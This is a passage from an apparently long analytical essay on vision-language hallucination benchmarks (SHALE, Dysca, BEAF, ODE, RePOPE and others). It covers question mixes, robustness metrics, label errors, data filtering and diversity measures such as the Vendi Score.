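For LLaVA-1.5 on the FLUX images, accuracy is 0.513, R is 0.329 and P is 0.847, which gives q = 0.67. The same calculation gives 0.41 for the Stable Diffusion images. The other models' figures closely match these, except for InstructBLIP's on Stable Diffusion, which may contain an error or come from different questions. About two-thirds of the FLUX questions were therefore about absent objects, compared with two-fifths of the Stable Diffusion ones, and this difference greatly affects the scores of models that tend to say "yes". The middle column below estimates what each model would have scored on the FLUX images with the Stable Diffusion mix of questions.

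| Model | FLUX (%) | FLUX, same mix (%) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniGPT-4 | 63.4 | 75 | 66.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 51.5 | 68 | 72.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 51.3 | 65 | 94.3 |
| CogVLM | 41.4 | 61 | 92.8 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 38.1 | 61 | 66.1 |

The mix accounts for about 20 of CogVLM's 51 points and for most of mPLUG-Owl's gain. It doesn't explain why CogVLM correctly rejected 82.8% of absent objects in the Stable Diffusion images but only 15.6% in the FLUX ones.

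The image generator could be responsible for much of that. Gao and colleagues compared natural and synthetic images with the same overall meaning, and found that models hallucinated more and answered "yes" less often on the synthetic ones. The reference answers could also be wrong. FLUX is a newer generator and may add more objects that the prompt didn't request, in which case some of CogVLM's "hallucinations" would be correct descriptions. People could check this by looking for the supposedly absent objects in a few hundred of the images.

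To measure the generator's effect, a builder would have to keep the pairs, prompts and questions the same and change only the generator. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with image editors in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*. In their method, EDCT, a model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer. An image editor then changes a detail that the explanation mentions, and the model answers and explains again. The score is the share of edits after which both the answer and the explanation fit the new picture. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.61 with one editor and 0.60 with another. Using a different language model to choose the details and judge the answers lowered these scores to 0.53 and 0.54.

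Repeated runs of EDCT had a standard deviation of about 0.04, so the choice between the two image editors made no detectable difference. But both editors were recent, and each redrew only part of a picture. Two generators several years apart that draw whole scenes could still differ a lot.

### When the list of objects is incomplete

ODE's CHAIR scores raise a similar doubt about the reference answers. Five models scored between 7.9% and 23.8% on AMBER, the benchmark that supplied ODE's object concepts, but between 38.9% and 59.9% on ODE's standard pairs. The share of CogVLM's captions with at least one hallucination rose from 30.2% to 89.1%, although the pictures were supposed to show simple scenes with two main objects.

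A generated picture might show a dog catching a frisbee on grass in front of some trees, while its object list includes only the dog and the frisbee. A caption that mentions all four objects is accurate, but CHAIR counts the grass and the trees as hallucinated, for a score of 50%.

More generally, let h be the true share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated, and c the share of correctly mentioned objects that are on the list. Then:

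measured CHAIR = 1 − (1 − h)c

The five models average 14.4% on AMBER and 50.2% on ODE's standard pairs. If their true rate were 14.4% on both, a c of 0.58 would explain the entire increase. ODE's lists include both the prompted objects and those an object detector finds, so c could be higher than 0.58.

Another of ODE's measures suggests that its object lists are short. On average, captions mentioned 77% of the listed objects on ODE and 55% on AMBER, as one would expect if ODE listed mainly the most prominent objects. Some of the increase in CHAIR is probably real, given what Gao and colleagues found about synthetic images. But the scores can't be compared across the two benchmarks until someone checks the captions against the pictures.

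### Ten ways to disturb an item

ODE varies what is in the picture. SHALE also disturbs the item in ten ways while keeping the question's subject the same. Four disturb the image: a new artistic style, corruption such as blur, adversarial noise (small pixel changes calculated to mislead a vision encoder) and distracting text inside the picture. Two disturb the wording. One replaces the wrong options with ones more similar to the right answer, such as "squirrel" instead of "goose" for a picture of a raccoon. The other starts the question with a misleading sentence, such as "There seems to be a squirrel in the forest". The last four each combine a misleading sentence with one of the image disturbances.

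Yan and colleagues report these averages for 21 models. Random guessing would get 38.1% of the discriminative items right.

| Disturbance | Discriminative (%) | Generative (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84.9 | 69.6 |
| New style | 84.0 | 66.8 |
| Corruption | 84.5 | 67.6 |
| Adversarial noise | 81.6 | 57.8 |
| Text in the picture | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Similar wrong options | 79.2 | – |
| Misleading sentence | 51.0 | – |
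| Misleading sentence and new style | 48.1 | – |
| Misleading sentence and corruption | 49.6 | – |
| Misleading sentence and adversarial noise | 44.5 | – |
| Misleading sentence and text in the picture | 36.9 | – |

Misleading words hurt performance far more than poor image quality did. The same was true in Dysca, where corrupting the images changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points, but printing a wrong answer on them lowered GPT-4o's score from 75.7% to 56.3%.

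The result for adversarial noise needs more careful interpretation because the noise affects some models more than others. Yan and colleagues calculated it to mislead one vision encoder from the EVA-CLIP family. Dysca's noise also targeted a model with an EVA-CLIP encoder. In Dysca's tests, the score of XComposer-VL, which uses such an encoder, fell from 71.4% to 30.3%, while the score of its successor, which uses a different encoder, fell only from 79.1% to 76.6%. An average under adversarial noise therefore depends partly on how many of the tested models use the targeted encoder.

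### What the resistance rate rewards

Yan and colleagues summarise a model's robustness with the resistance rate:

resistance rate = items right both with and without the disturbance / items right without it

If a model answers 80 of 100 undisturbed items correctly and still gets 60 of those 80 right after the disturbance, its resistance rate is 75%. The average resistance rate for discriminative items was 66.8% across the ten disturbances and 21 models.

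Some of that comes from luck. If a disturbance made a picture useless and the model simply guessed, it would still get about 38% of the answers right. Its resistance rate would be 38% with no resistance at all. A simple correction rescales the rate so that guessing scores 0:

corrected rate = (resistance rate − guessing rate) / (1 − guessing rate)

This turns the average of 66.8% into about 46%. The correction is approximate because a misleading sentence can push a model towards a particular wrong option and make it score below chance.

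The metric also ignores wrong answers that become right. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 78.8% of undisturbed items right and had a resistance rate of 59.1%, so answers that stayed right made up 0.788 × 0.591, or 46.6%, of all items. Its average accuracy under the ten disturbances was 53.5%. The remaining 7 points must come from the 21.2% of items it first got wrong, so about a third of its errors turned into correct answers. The disturbances can't have made those pictures easier to understand, so much of the change in its answers looks like chance.

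A more serious problem is that a model can get a high resistance rate while ignoring the input. A model that answers "yes" to every yes/no question gets half of them right, and it gets the same half right after any disturbance that doesn't change the correct answers, so its resistance rate on those questions is 100%. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B had the second-highest resistance rate on discriminative items, 85.7%, but only one model had lower accuracy without disturbances. Its high resistance rate could reflect real robustness or a tendency to give the same answer regardless of the input, and the metric can't distinguish between the two.

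### Changing the style

SHALE's style change also breaks the rule that nothing else should change, because Yan and colleagues add the new style to the prompt and the generator draws a new picture. A watercolour of a brown bear in front of a television may show a smaller bear, a different room or a television that is hard to recognise. The average fell by only 0.9 points on discriminative items, so new styles did little harm overall. But when a single answer changes, nobody can tell whether the watercolour style or the new scene caused it.

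A second picture in the original style would provide a baseline. If 8% of answers changed between two ordinary pictures from the same prompt, and 10% changed between an ordinary picture and a watercolour, the style would account for only about 2 of those 10 percentage points.

Dysca measures sensitivity to style across a whole benchmark instead of item by item. Zhang and colleagues calculate a model's score S_i in each of 51 styles and take the variance:

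style sensitivity = (1/51) × Σ (S_i − average score)²

Lower values mean more consistent scores. Values for the 26 models range from 0.8 for GLM-4V to 8.5 for one version of BLIP2. The square root gives the typical difference between a model's scores and their average, which is 0.9 percentage points for GLM-4V and 2.9 for that version of BLIP2.

Even a model insensitive to style would show some variance in accuracy across styles, because Dysca's 156,000 undisturbed questions include only about 3,060 per style. If the questions were independent, sampling noise alone would give a model with accuracy p a variance of about 10,000 × p(1 − p)/3,060, which is 0.5 for GLM-4V and 0.7 for BLIP2. Most of GLM-4V's 0.8 could therefore be sampling noise, especially since related questions make the noise larger. BLIP2's variance is much too high to be explained this way.

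Like the resistance rate, this metric can make a weak model look good, because a model that makes little use of the images can't drop much in score when their style changes. One version of MiniGPT-4 has a sensitivity of only 1.7, but its overall score is 41.4%, not far above the 35.4% it gets without seeing any images.

### Removing one object from a photograph

BEAF avoids much of this trouble by editing existing photographs so that the right answer changes. Moon and colleagues took 500 MSCOCO photographs and made 1,727 edited versions, each with one kind of object removed. A segmentation program outlined the object, and a second program filled the area with plausible background. People then sorted the results and repaired leftover shadows and fragments by hand.

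Suppose a photograph shows an apple, and the edited version doesn't. The right answer to "Is there an apple in this image?" changes from "yes" to "no". A model's two answers can combine in four ways, each with its own metric:

- "yes", then "no": true understanding
- "no", then "yes": ignorance
- "yes" both times: positive stubbornness
- "no" both times: negative stubbornness

Each metric is the percentage of such question pairs with that outcome, so the four add up to 100. Tossing a coin would give about 25 for each. A model that always says "yes" would get 0 for true understanding but a perfect resistance rate on yes/no questions.

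LLaVA-1.5-13B had an ordinary accuracy of 74.9% on BEAF, but its true understanding was only 24.3%. Its positive stubbornness was 72.0%, which means that in most cases it recognised the object in the original photograph and still reported it after it had been removed, rather than guessing. Ordinary accuracy doesn't reveal this because each edited picture has about twelve questions, and most of them concern other objects. InstructBLIP-13B, which had a high resistance rate on SHALE, had a positive stubbornness of 84.4%. This makes it more likely that its resistance rate was partly due to repeating its earlier answers. Shikra did best, with a true understanding of 52.7%.

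A fifth metric, indecision, covers objects that the edit didn't affect. It is the share of question pairs in which the model was right about one version of the picture and wrong about the other. For the six models, it ranged from 5.2% to 7.0%. This is the kind of baseline that SHALE's style change lacks. If the edits had seriously disturbed the rest of the scene, many more of these answers should have changed.

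The remaining scene probably explains much of why models still report missing objects. *HII-DPO* (2026) calls it scene-conditioned hallucination when a model reports a missing object because the surroundings suggest it. Leakage could also contribute, since a model that had memorised the original MSCOCO photograph might still report the apple. A builder could separate the two causes by repeating the test with recent photographs.

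### Smaller edits and more kinds of change

BEAF can only remove objects, but newer image editors can also change an object's colour, material or position. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) uses them to make 1,776 pairs of pictures from 80 scenes, with 16 types of edit. On average, 8% of the pixels differ within a pair, compared with 97% in earlier benchmarks of the same kind, because the two pictures in those benchmarks usually showed different scenes. Each scene has about 22 edited versions, so an evaluator can tell whether a model has trouble with the scene or with a type of edit.

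The models in this test are dual encoders, which rate how well a caption matches an image rather than answer questions. Each item has two images and two captions, so the model gives four ratings. It passes if it rates both correct matches higher than both incorrect ones. With random ratings, the chance of passing is 1/6, because there are six equally likely ways to choose which two of the four ratings are highest.

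All 22 models scored at or below chance, although they had done well on earlier benchmarks. A model can score below chance because, if two pictures look almost identical to it, it rates the same caption higher for both and fails every time. The result shows how much uncontrolled differences between pictures can help a model. When one picture shows a garden and the other a kitchen, a model can match the captions without noticing whether the tin is red or blue.

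Careful control still requires people to check the edits. Delisle and Perona checked every edit by hand and rejected 22.4% of them, because the requested change hadn't worked or something else had changed too. They rejected 41% of edits that changed whether an object was present and 35% of edits that swapped materials between objects. In *MinCU*, Mu, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated about 13,800 edited images. Their automatic check removed 12.5%, and human annotators removed about 15% of the rest. The two papers' rejection rates aren't directly comparable, because Mu and colleagues kept only pairs that two annotators rated "excellent".

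EDCT automates part of this check. A program outlines the object that the edit should change and measures how many pixels differ inside and outside the outline. It accepts an edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside. The second limit is loose, since a quarter of the background could change and the edit would still pass. In a sample of 128 edits, however, the program's decisions matched one human annotator's on 90% and the other's on 95%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 87%.

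Even after a clean edit, the right answer still has to be worked out. If a model says that a picture shows a car because of its headlights, tyres and windscreen, removing the headlights shouldn't change the answer. Ding and colleagues therefore accept an unchanged answer when the remaining evidence supports it, as long as the new explanation no longer mentions the headlights. An LLM judge decides this, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the careful editing removed. VS-Bench, a set of 800 image pairs used in *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), avoids the problem by changing only details that determine the answer. People checked that the question still made sense for both pictures and that the two had different right answers.

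## How quality filters and label errors change the test

People checked VS-Bench's 800 image pairs by hand, but Dysca has about 78,000 undisturbed pictures, so programs have to do most of the checking.

In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) measured how often image generators fail to draw what the prompt requests. They gave five generators prompts of three or four sentences that specified objects, their positions and where any animals or people were looking. Human annotators compared each sentence with the picture. Only 34.1% of the sentences were entirely correct with Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 91.0% with Gemini 3 Pro Image. SHALE also uses Stable Diffusion 3.5, but with much shorter prompts, so it probably has fewer failures. Many of its reference answers would still be wrong without a filter.

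A filter can also remove good items. If those items are harder than the ones it keeps, the test becomes easier, even if every remaining reference answer is right.

### Dysca's four cleaning steps

Zhang and colleagues clean their data as follows:

1. They remove subjects and attributes that are hard to draw, along with backgrounds and styles that interfere with the content.
2. They score each picture against its prompt with CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image, and drop pictures below 0.75. For pictures of written words, they use a text-recognition program instead.
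3. They give the items to the six best models and drop those that the models answer wrongly, or for which the models report that the right answer isn't among the options.
4. They look for words that often lead to bad items, delete those words from the pools and drop every item that uses them.

Together, these steps removed nearly 40% of the samples, or about two for every three that stayed.

The choice of concepts makes some questions easier before the generator draws anything. Dysca has eight "easily distinguishable" colours, four ages (14, 25, 40 and 80) and 20 professions with a distinctive look. A model never has to tell navy from black or a 25-year-old from a 30-year-old. The benchmark also doesn't cover concepts that the generator can't draw.

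Using models to filter items risks removing the ones that models fail, which are the ones a hallucination benchmark needs. Zhang and colleagues answer that nearly 100% of the items dropped this way were faulty. I find this plausible, because when six strong models all fail to detect a kettle in an image, the generator most likely didn't draw one.

The strength of this defence depends on how many of the six models had to fail an item before it was removed, which the paper doesn't make clear. If one wrong answer had been enough, all six models would have perfect scores on the remaining items. None does, and even GLM-4V, the best of them, answered only 87.2% of the true-or-false questions about written text correctly. Removal must therefore have required more than one model to fail, and perhaps all six.

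Even so, the defence is limited, because Zhang and colleagues don't say how many of the dropped items they checked, and a picture that all six models get wrong might also look badly drawn to a person. Any valid items lost would also have been the most useful for testing later models. If all six models fail ten valid items and the filter removes them, a seventh model that could solve them gets no credit.

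The defence also doesn't apply to deleting words, which certainly removes good items. If a generator draws half of its salmon badly, deleting "salmon" removes the well-drawn half too. The deleted words may also be ones that are hard for models. Zhang and colleagues found that models did poorly on marine animals, and suggest that pictures of ocean life are hard to collect. Image generators learn from similar collections, so they may draw the same animals badly.

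The remaining items seem to be good. Zhang and colleagues inspected 7,700 images, a tenth of the undisturbed set, and found 167 (2.2%) that had wrong content or could lead to wrong answers. This is well below the 6% error rate they cite for ImageNet. If faulty images have as many questions as other images, these errors can change a model's accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points.

They also compared scores with and without the 167 images and found changes of at most 0.6 points, but this is weaker evidence. Their scores before removal cover the whole benchmark. If their scores after removal do too, about 1,500 faulty images remain in the nine-tenths that nobody inspected.

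### How removing hard items lowers the error rate

An audit of the remaining items can't show how many good items the filter removed. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, all with correct reference answers. A model gets 5% of the 800 easy items wrong and 40% of the 200 hard ones. The filter keeps 95% of the easy items but only half of the hard ones, perhaps because their pictures are more crowded.

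| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Items before filtering | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors before filtering | 40 | 80 | 120 (12.0%) |
| Items after filtering | 760 | 100 | 860 |
| Errors after filtering | 38 | 40 | 78 (9.1%) |

The model's error rate falls from 12.0% to 9.1%, although an audit of the 860 remaining items would find nothing wrong with them.

The filter can also change which model looks better. A second model that fails on 3% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones has a true error rate of 12.4%, slightly worse than the first model's. After filtering, its error rate is 8.5%, so it appears better than the first.

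This example assumes that the filter removes hard items regardless of how the model answers them. If the filter instead removed the hard items that the model fails, all 80 of those errors would disappear. The remaining 38 errors among 860 items would give an error rate of 4.4%.

A builder can partly correct for this by recording how many items of each kind the filter keeps. Dividing each kind's remaining errors by the share of its items kept gives 38/0.95 + 40/0.5 = 120, the original number of errors. This works only if the hard items that remain resemble those that were removed, so it can't correct for a filter that selects items by whether models fail them.

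### Human review in SHALE and object detection in ODE

SHALE's filter sends doubtful pictures to people instead of deleting them. Yan and colleagues use two models to calculate VQAScore, the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. A person reviews the picture if the average score is below 0.85 or the variance between the models is above 0.5. A crowded but correct picture can therefore stay in the benchmark.

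The variance rule seems redundant. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the variance of two scores can't exceed 0.5. If "variance" here means the difference between the scores, a difference above 0.5 would put the average below 0.75, which is already low enough to trigger a review.

Yan and colleagues then inspected 500 images from the final dataset. Nearly all matched their prompts, and fewer than 5% had minor flaws, such as small distortions, that didn't affect the match. This figure isn't comparable with Dysca's 2.2%, which counts more serious faults.

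SHALE has 18 categories, so a sample of 500 has only about 28 images per category if they are evenly spread. That is enough to show that the dataset as a whole is in good condition, but not that every category is. For example, the highest score on size relations was 80.0%, and Yan and colleagues conclude that models have trouble with them. They may be right, but if the generator drew the wrong relative sizes in 10% of those pictures, even a perfect model would score about 90%.

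For ODE, Tu and colleagues generate several pictures of each scene and discard those in which the object detector's confidence in the expected objects is below 0.65. This threshold isn't comparable to Dysca's 0.75 or SHALE's 0.85, because the three scores measure different things.

Detectors tend to be most confident about large, unobstructed objects, and the image prompts also ask for a "clear and obvious entity". ODE therefore mostly tests whether models hallucinate when the main objects are easy to see. This may be one reason why fictional pairs were no harder than standard ones in the object questions, since an image of a dog and a toaster stays in the test only if both are clearly visible. The detector checks only whether the objects are present, so if the prompt asks for a black running dog and the generator draws a brown sitting one, the image can pass. The reference answers about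 the dog's color and action will then be wrong.

### Errors that automatic checkers miss

Saito and colleagues tested how well models can find such mistakes by asking each model to rate how closely a sentence matched a picture. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a correct sentence gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows the results for GPT-5, the best checker on average.

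| Image generator | Sentences drawn correctly (%) | GPT-5 as checker, AUROC (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 79.7 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 87.8 | 71.9 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 90.6 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 91.0 | 67.4 |

Better generators make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to detect. A builder who switches to a newer generator will start with cleaner data, but the filter will remove a smaller share of the errors in it.

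Saito and colleagues also tested checkers on captions that models had written for existing pictures. TripletCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to notice how objects and attributes are combined, averaged 52.0%, barely better than guessing. Dysca's CLIP filter probably does better, because a missing kettle is easier to notice than a subtle error in a 17-word sentence. Larger models did better than TripletCLIP but were weak at finding wrong numbers and directions. SHALE tests both count and orientation, so such errors may be especially likely to survive its filter.

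Strict filtering can still reduce errors, but it discards most of the data. When Saito and colleagues kept only the 20% of sentences in GPT-4o's captions that Llama 4 rated highest, the error rate fell from about 8.2% to 5.0%.

The sentences that remain after filtering may also be easier. Checkers gave higher ratings to sentences near the start of a caption, whether or not they were correct, and opening sentences tend to give a general overview. A filter based on these ratings would favour "A dog is playing in a park" over a later sentence about which way the dog is facing. Checkers were also unusually poor at finding errors in their own captions, so it is better to use different models to write and filter items.

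Human labels also contain errors. Saito and colleagues screened their annotators and reviewed their work, but when they rechecked 539 of their own labelled sentences, 3% of the labels were wrong.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Wrong labels usually make a good model look worse. Let a be the model's true accuracy on yes/no items and e the share of items with the wrong reference answer. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the model scores a point when it and the label are both right or both wrong:

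measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Label errors matter more as models improve. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 98% of the time scores 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 93.2%. Its apparent error rate is 6.8%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. A model that is right 60% of the time scores 59%, a loss of only one point.

Label errors also make models look more alike. The formula can be rewritten as e + a(1 − 2e), so the measured difference between any two models is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 0.9 here.

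Wrong labels cause most of the strong model's apparent errors. Across 1,000 items, 68 of its answers are marked wrong, but 49 of those (72%) are right and 19 are wrong.

### POPE with corrected labels

An error rate of 5% is realistic even for POPE's human-made labels. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs and agree on whether each object was present, absent or ambiguous. About 5.5% of the original labels were wrong overall, including 9.3% of the "yes" labels and 1.7% of the "no" labels. Another 13.8% of the "yes" labels and 4.3% of the "no" labels were ambiguous.

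The original annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people in the background or behind glass. One ambiguous case is whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. The error rate among "no" items was lowest in the random version of POPE, at 0.3%, compared with 2.6% in the popular version and 2.2% in the adversarial one. This is probably because an object that often appears alongside others in the picture is more likely to be there without the annotators having noticed it.

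Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and rescored the answers of 17 models. The table shows scores for five of the models, averaged over POPE's three versions.

| Model | "Yes" answers on POPE (%) | F1 on POPE (%) | Rank | F1 on RePOPE (%) | Rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0 | 90.1 | 1 | 91.3 | 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0 | 89.9 | 3 | 94.2 | 1 |
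| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8 | 89.7 | 4 | 91.1 | 12 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7 | 88.7 | 12 | 94.1 | 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2 | 87.4 | 14 | 92.9 | 4 |

The old labels rewarded models that said "yes" too readily, a serious fault in a hallucination test. A model got a point for calling the scooter a motorcycle, while a more careful model lost one. InternVL2.5-78B's recall rose from 83.1% to 93.4% with the new labels and without the ambiguous items, and the gap between the best and worst of the 17 models grew from 4.4 to 6.0 points.

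RePOPE's smaller share of "yes" answers could account for part of the change in ranking, but it explains little of InternVL2.5-26B's fall. About 43% of RePOPE's items have the answer "yes", compared with half of POPE's, and this lowers the F1 of models that often answer "yes". If I use the published counts to recalculate F1 for an even mix of "yes" and "no" items, InternVL2.5-26B still ranks only about eighth.

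Text-only tests have the same problem. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD, a test in which AI systems turn questions into database queries. Accuracy rose for 12 of the 16 systems after the correction. One system, CHESS, went from 62% to 81%, while another fell from 56% to 52%.

A recent result on POPE is close to the 72% in the calculation above. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method that lets a vision-language system answer after a single look at a picture when the answer seems reliable. Under POPE's labels, 234 of these quick answers were wrong. According to RePOPE, 137 of them were right and 41 were about ambiguous items, so only 56, or 24%, were clear errors. The wrong labels also made the method's reliability score look worse than it was. In one setup, its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 80.5%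 to 89.6% with the corrected labels.

This supports Zhang and colleagues' view that items which strong models fail are often faulty. Still, having people review these items would be safer than deleting them automatically. Reviewing only these items would also be one-sided, because it can turn apparent errors into correct answers but never the reverse. On the random version of POPE, wrong "yes" answers nearly doubled for most models after relabelling, largely because the models had made the same mistakes as the annotators. To find such cases, a builder also has to recheck a random sample of the items that models seemed to get right.

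## How diversity is measured

A benchmark can have correct reference answers even if all its items test nearly the same thing. Builders therefore also claim diversity, and usually support the claim by listing what the dataset contains. SHALE, for example, lists 12 perception aspects and six domains.

In 2007 Andy Stirling drew together definitions of diversity from ecology, economics and technology studies, and separated three components:

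- variety: how many categories there are
- balance: how evenly the items fall into them
- disparity: how much the categories differ from each other

A set of 98 photographs of dogs, one of a cat and one of a wolf has a variety of three. A set of 34 photographs of dogs, 33 of road signs and 33 X-rays has the same variety but far more balance and disparity.

"12 aspects and six domains" describes only variety, and would still be true if nearly all of the items were about colour. SHALE's sports, politics and culture domains seem to have 32, 144 and 112 items on undisturbed pictures, so at least these three are not well balanced. The counts also don't measure disparity. Size relations and spatial relations both require a model to compare two objects, while reading text in a scene is quite a different task, but each of the three counts as one aspect.

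### The effective number of categories

A measure from ecology combines variety and balance in one figure, as Friedman and Dieng explain in *The Vendi Score* (2023). Let p_i be the share of items in category i. Then:

Shannon entropy H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

effective number of categories = exp(H)

With k categories of equal size, each share is 1/k, the entropy is ln k, and the effective number is k. Unequal shares lower the effective number. For two categories, it is 2 if each has half of the items and 1.38 if the split is 90% to 10%. For SHALE's three domains, it is about 2.6.

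Zhang and colleagues publish the number of items in each of Dysca's 20 subtasks, from 12,232 for background to 907 for TV shows. Background has a 0.080 share of the 152,686 total items and contributes −0.080 × ln 0.080, or 0.20, to the entropy. TV shows have a share of 0.006 and contribute 0.03. The 20 contributions sum to 2.83, and exp(2.83) is about 17.0. By this measure, Dysca is about as diverse as a benchmark with 17 subtasks of equal size.

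That is a fairly good balance, but small categories have little effect on the figure. If Zhang and colleagues deleted all the questions about TV shows, the effective number would fall only from 17.0 to 16.6, yet an evaluator who needs to know whether a model recognises TV shows would have no questions left to test it with.

The figure also depends on what counts as a category. Subtasks of similar size can differ greatly inside, because Zhang and colleagues fill them from pools of very different sizes:

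| Subtask | Items | Values in the pool | Items per value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Background | 12,232 | 20 | 612 |
| Gender | 9,373 | 2 | 4,687 |
| Text | 6,748 | up to 5,000 | 1.3 or more |
| Movie | 2,812 | 106 | 27 |
| TV shows | 907 | 20 | 45 |

The gender subtask has more items than the text subtask, but its questions have only two possible answers, while the text questions draw on thousands of different words. A count of subtasks doesn't reflect this difference, because each subtask counts as one category.

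### Four subtasks about the same faces

The age, gender, expression and race subtasks have exactly 9,373 items each. Subtasks built separately would be unlikely to have identical counts, so these four may share images, which is worth checking.

Judging by Dysca's procedure, the four subtasks almost certainly ask about the same portraits. Each record in its database produces one prompt, one picture and a set of questions about that picture. The prompt for a portrait specifies all four properties, for instance a smiling 25-year-old African man, and Zhang and colleagues print this example with one question filed under each subtask. The question filed under race asks whether the person is female, which may be a slip in the example or a mistake in the data.

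The effective number of 17 counts the four face categories separately. If an evaluator merges them into one, 17 categories remain and the effective number falls to about 12, because a quarter of all items are now in a single category. An effective number of 17 is reasonable for someone interested in skills, since recognising age and recognising an expression are different skills, while 12 is better for someone interested in how many kinds of picture the benchmark contains.

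The portraits also repeat a small set of attributes. Four ages, two genders, five races and three expressions make 120 combinations, so the 37,492 questions in these subtasks average about 312 per combination. Backgrounds and artistic styles add variety, but no portrait shows an age or expression outside these sets, such as a 60-year-old or a bored face.

### Measuring distances between items

Counting categories requires someone to define them, and the count doesn't reflect any differences within a category. Measures based on embeddings don't need categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for a picture or a text, and items that the model treats as similar get similar lists. An evaluator can then calculate the distance between any two items.

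The most common measure is the mean pairwise distance. For n items, with a distance d_ij between items i and j, it is the average over all pairs:

mean pairwise distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d_ij, summed over all pairs with i < j

The mean distance between pairs of items is easy to understand but changes very little once a dataset is moderately varied. Suppose a large dataset consists of k equal groups, with a distance of 0 between items in the same group and 1 between items in different groups. The mean distance is then about 1 − 1/k, the probability that two random items belong to different groups. Going from 10 groups to 50 raises it only from 0.90 to 0.98.

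Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi Score to avoid this problem. It starts from a table K of similarities, in which 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. The evaluator divides the table by n and calculates its eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_n, which measure how much of the table lies along each of n independent directions. These eigenvalues are never negative and add up to 1, so they can take the place of category shares in the earlier formula:

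Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

Take four pictures, two identical ones of a brown bear and two identical ones of a red kettle. The bears have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the kettles:

| | Bear 1 | Bear 2 | Kettle 1 | Kettle 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bear 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bear 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kettle 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Kettle 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing by 4 gives eigenvalues of 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. The entropy is ln 2 and the Vendi Score is 2, the number of different pictures. Four completely different pictures would give eigenvalues of 1/4 each and a score of 4. In the dataset with k equal groups, the score would rise from 10 to 50.

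The Vendi Score also accounts for disparity. If each bear had a similarity of 0.5 to each kettle, because all four pictures had the same background, the eigenvalues would be 3/4, 1/4, 0 and 0, and the score would fall to 1.75.

It can also detect a pattern that the mean distance misses. Suppose that two pictures have a similarity of 1 if they share both object and colour, 0.5 if they share one of these, and 0 if they share neither. Compare the four pictures above with a second set that contains a brown bear, a red bear, a brown kettle and a red kettle:

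| Measure | Two brown bears, two red kettles | One picture of each combination |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Vendi Score | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Effective number of combinations | 2.00 | 4.00 |

In the first set, the object always predicts the colour, so a model could answer correctly by remembering that bears are brown, without learning anything about colour. The mean distance is the same for both sets. The effective number of combinations, which treats each pairing of object and colour as a separate category, is highest for the second set because it ignores partial similarity. The Vendi Score lies in between because a brown bear and a red bear are half alike.

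### The choice of embedding

The similarities in this example came from a rule that compared objects and colours. With a rule that compared only objects, the Vendi Score of the second set would drop from 2.83 to 2, although the pictures would be the same. Friedman and Dieng see this dependence on the rule as an advantage, because users can choose the kind of diversity they care about. However, a Vendi Score is hard to interpret when it is reported without its similarity rule.

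When diversity is measured with embeddings, the rule for which images count as similar is implicit in the embedding model. An embedding that mainly reflects artistic style would place a watercolour bear close to a watercolour kettle and far from a photographed bear. Dysca's 51 styles would then raise its diversity score a lot, while a new animal would add little. If the embedding mainly reflected objects, a new animal would raise the score a lot and the styles would add little.

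Embeddings may miss some differences entirely. Researchers often produce image embeddings with CLIP, a dual encoder, which is the type of model that failed Delisle and Perona's test with small edits. A benchmark with many carefully edited pairs could look repetitive in such an embedding, even though these edits make its questions useful.

Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, recommend calculating diversity in several embeddings, chosen to suit the kind of diversity the dataset's builder claims. If the dataset looks more diverse than another in only one embedding, the builder should say which.

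### Which measures work

Nobody can tell from a formula alone how a measure will behave on real data. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, built a test called EmbDivBench to find out. They collected 21 measures and applied them to datasets whose diversity they had set themselves. Each dataset had 10,000 items. For each of Stirling's components, they made a series of five datasets in which only that component changed:

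| Component | Least diverse dataset | Most diverse dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10 categories | 50 categories |
| Balance | One of 50 categories has half of the items | 50 categories of equal size |
| Disparity | 50 categories from 10 broad groups | 50 categories from 50 broad groups |

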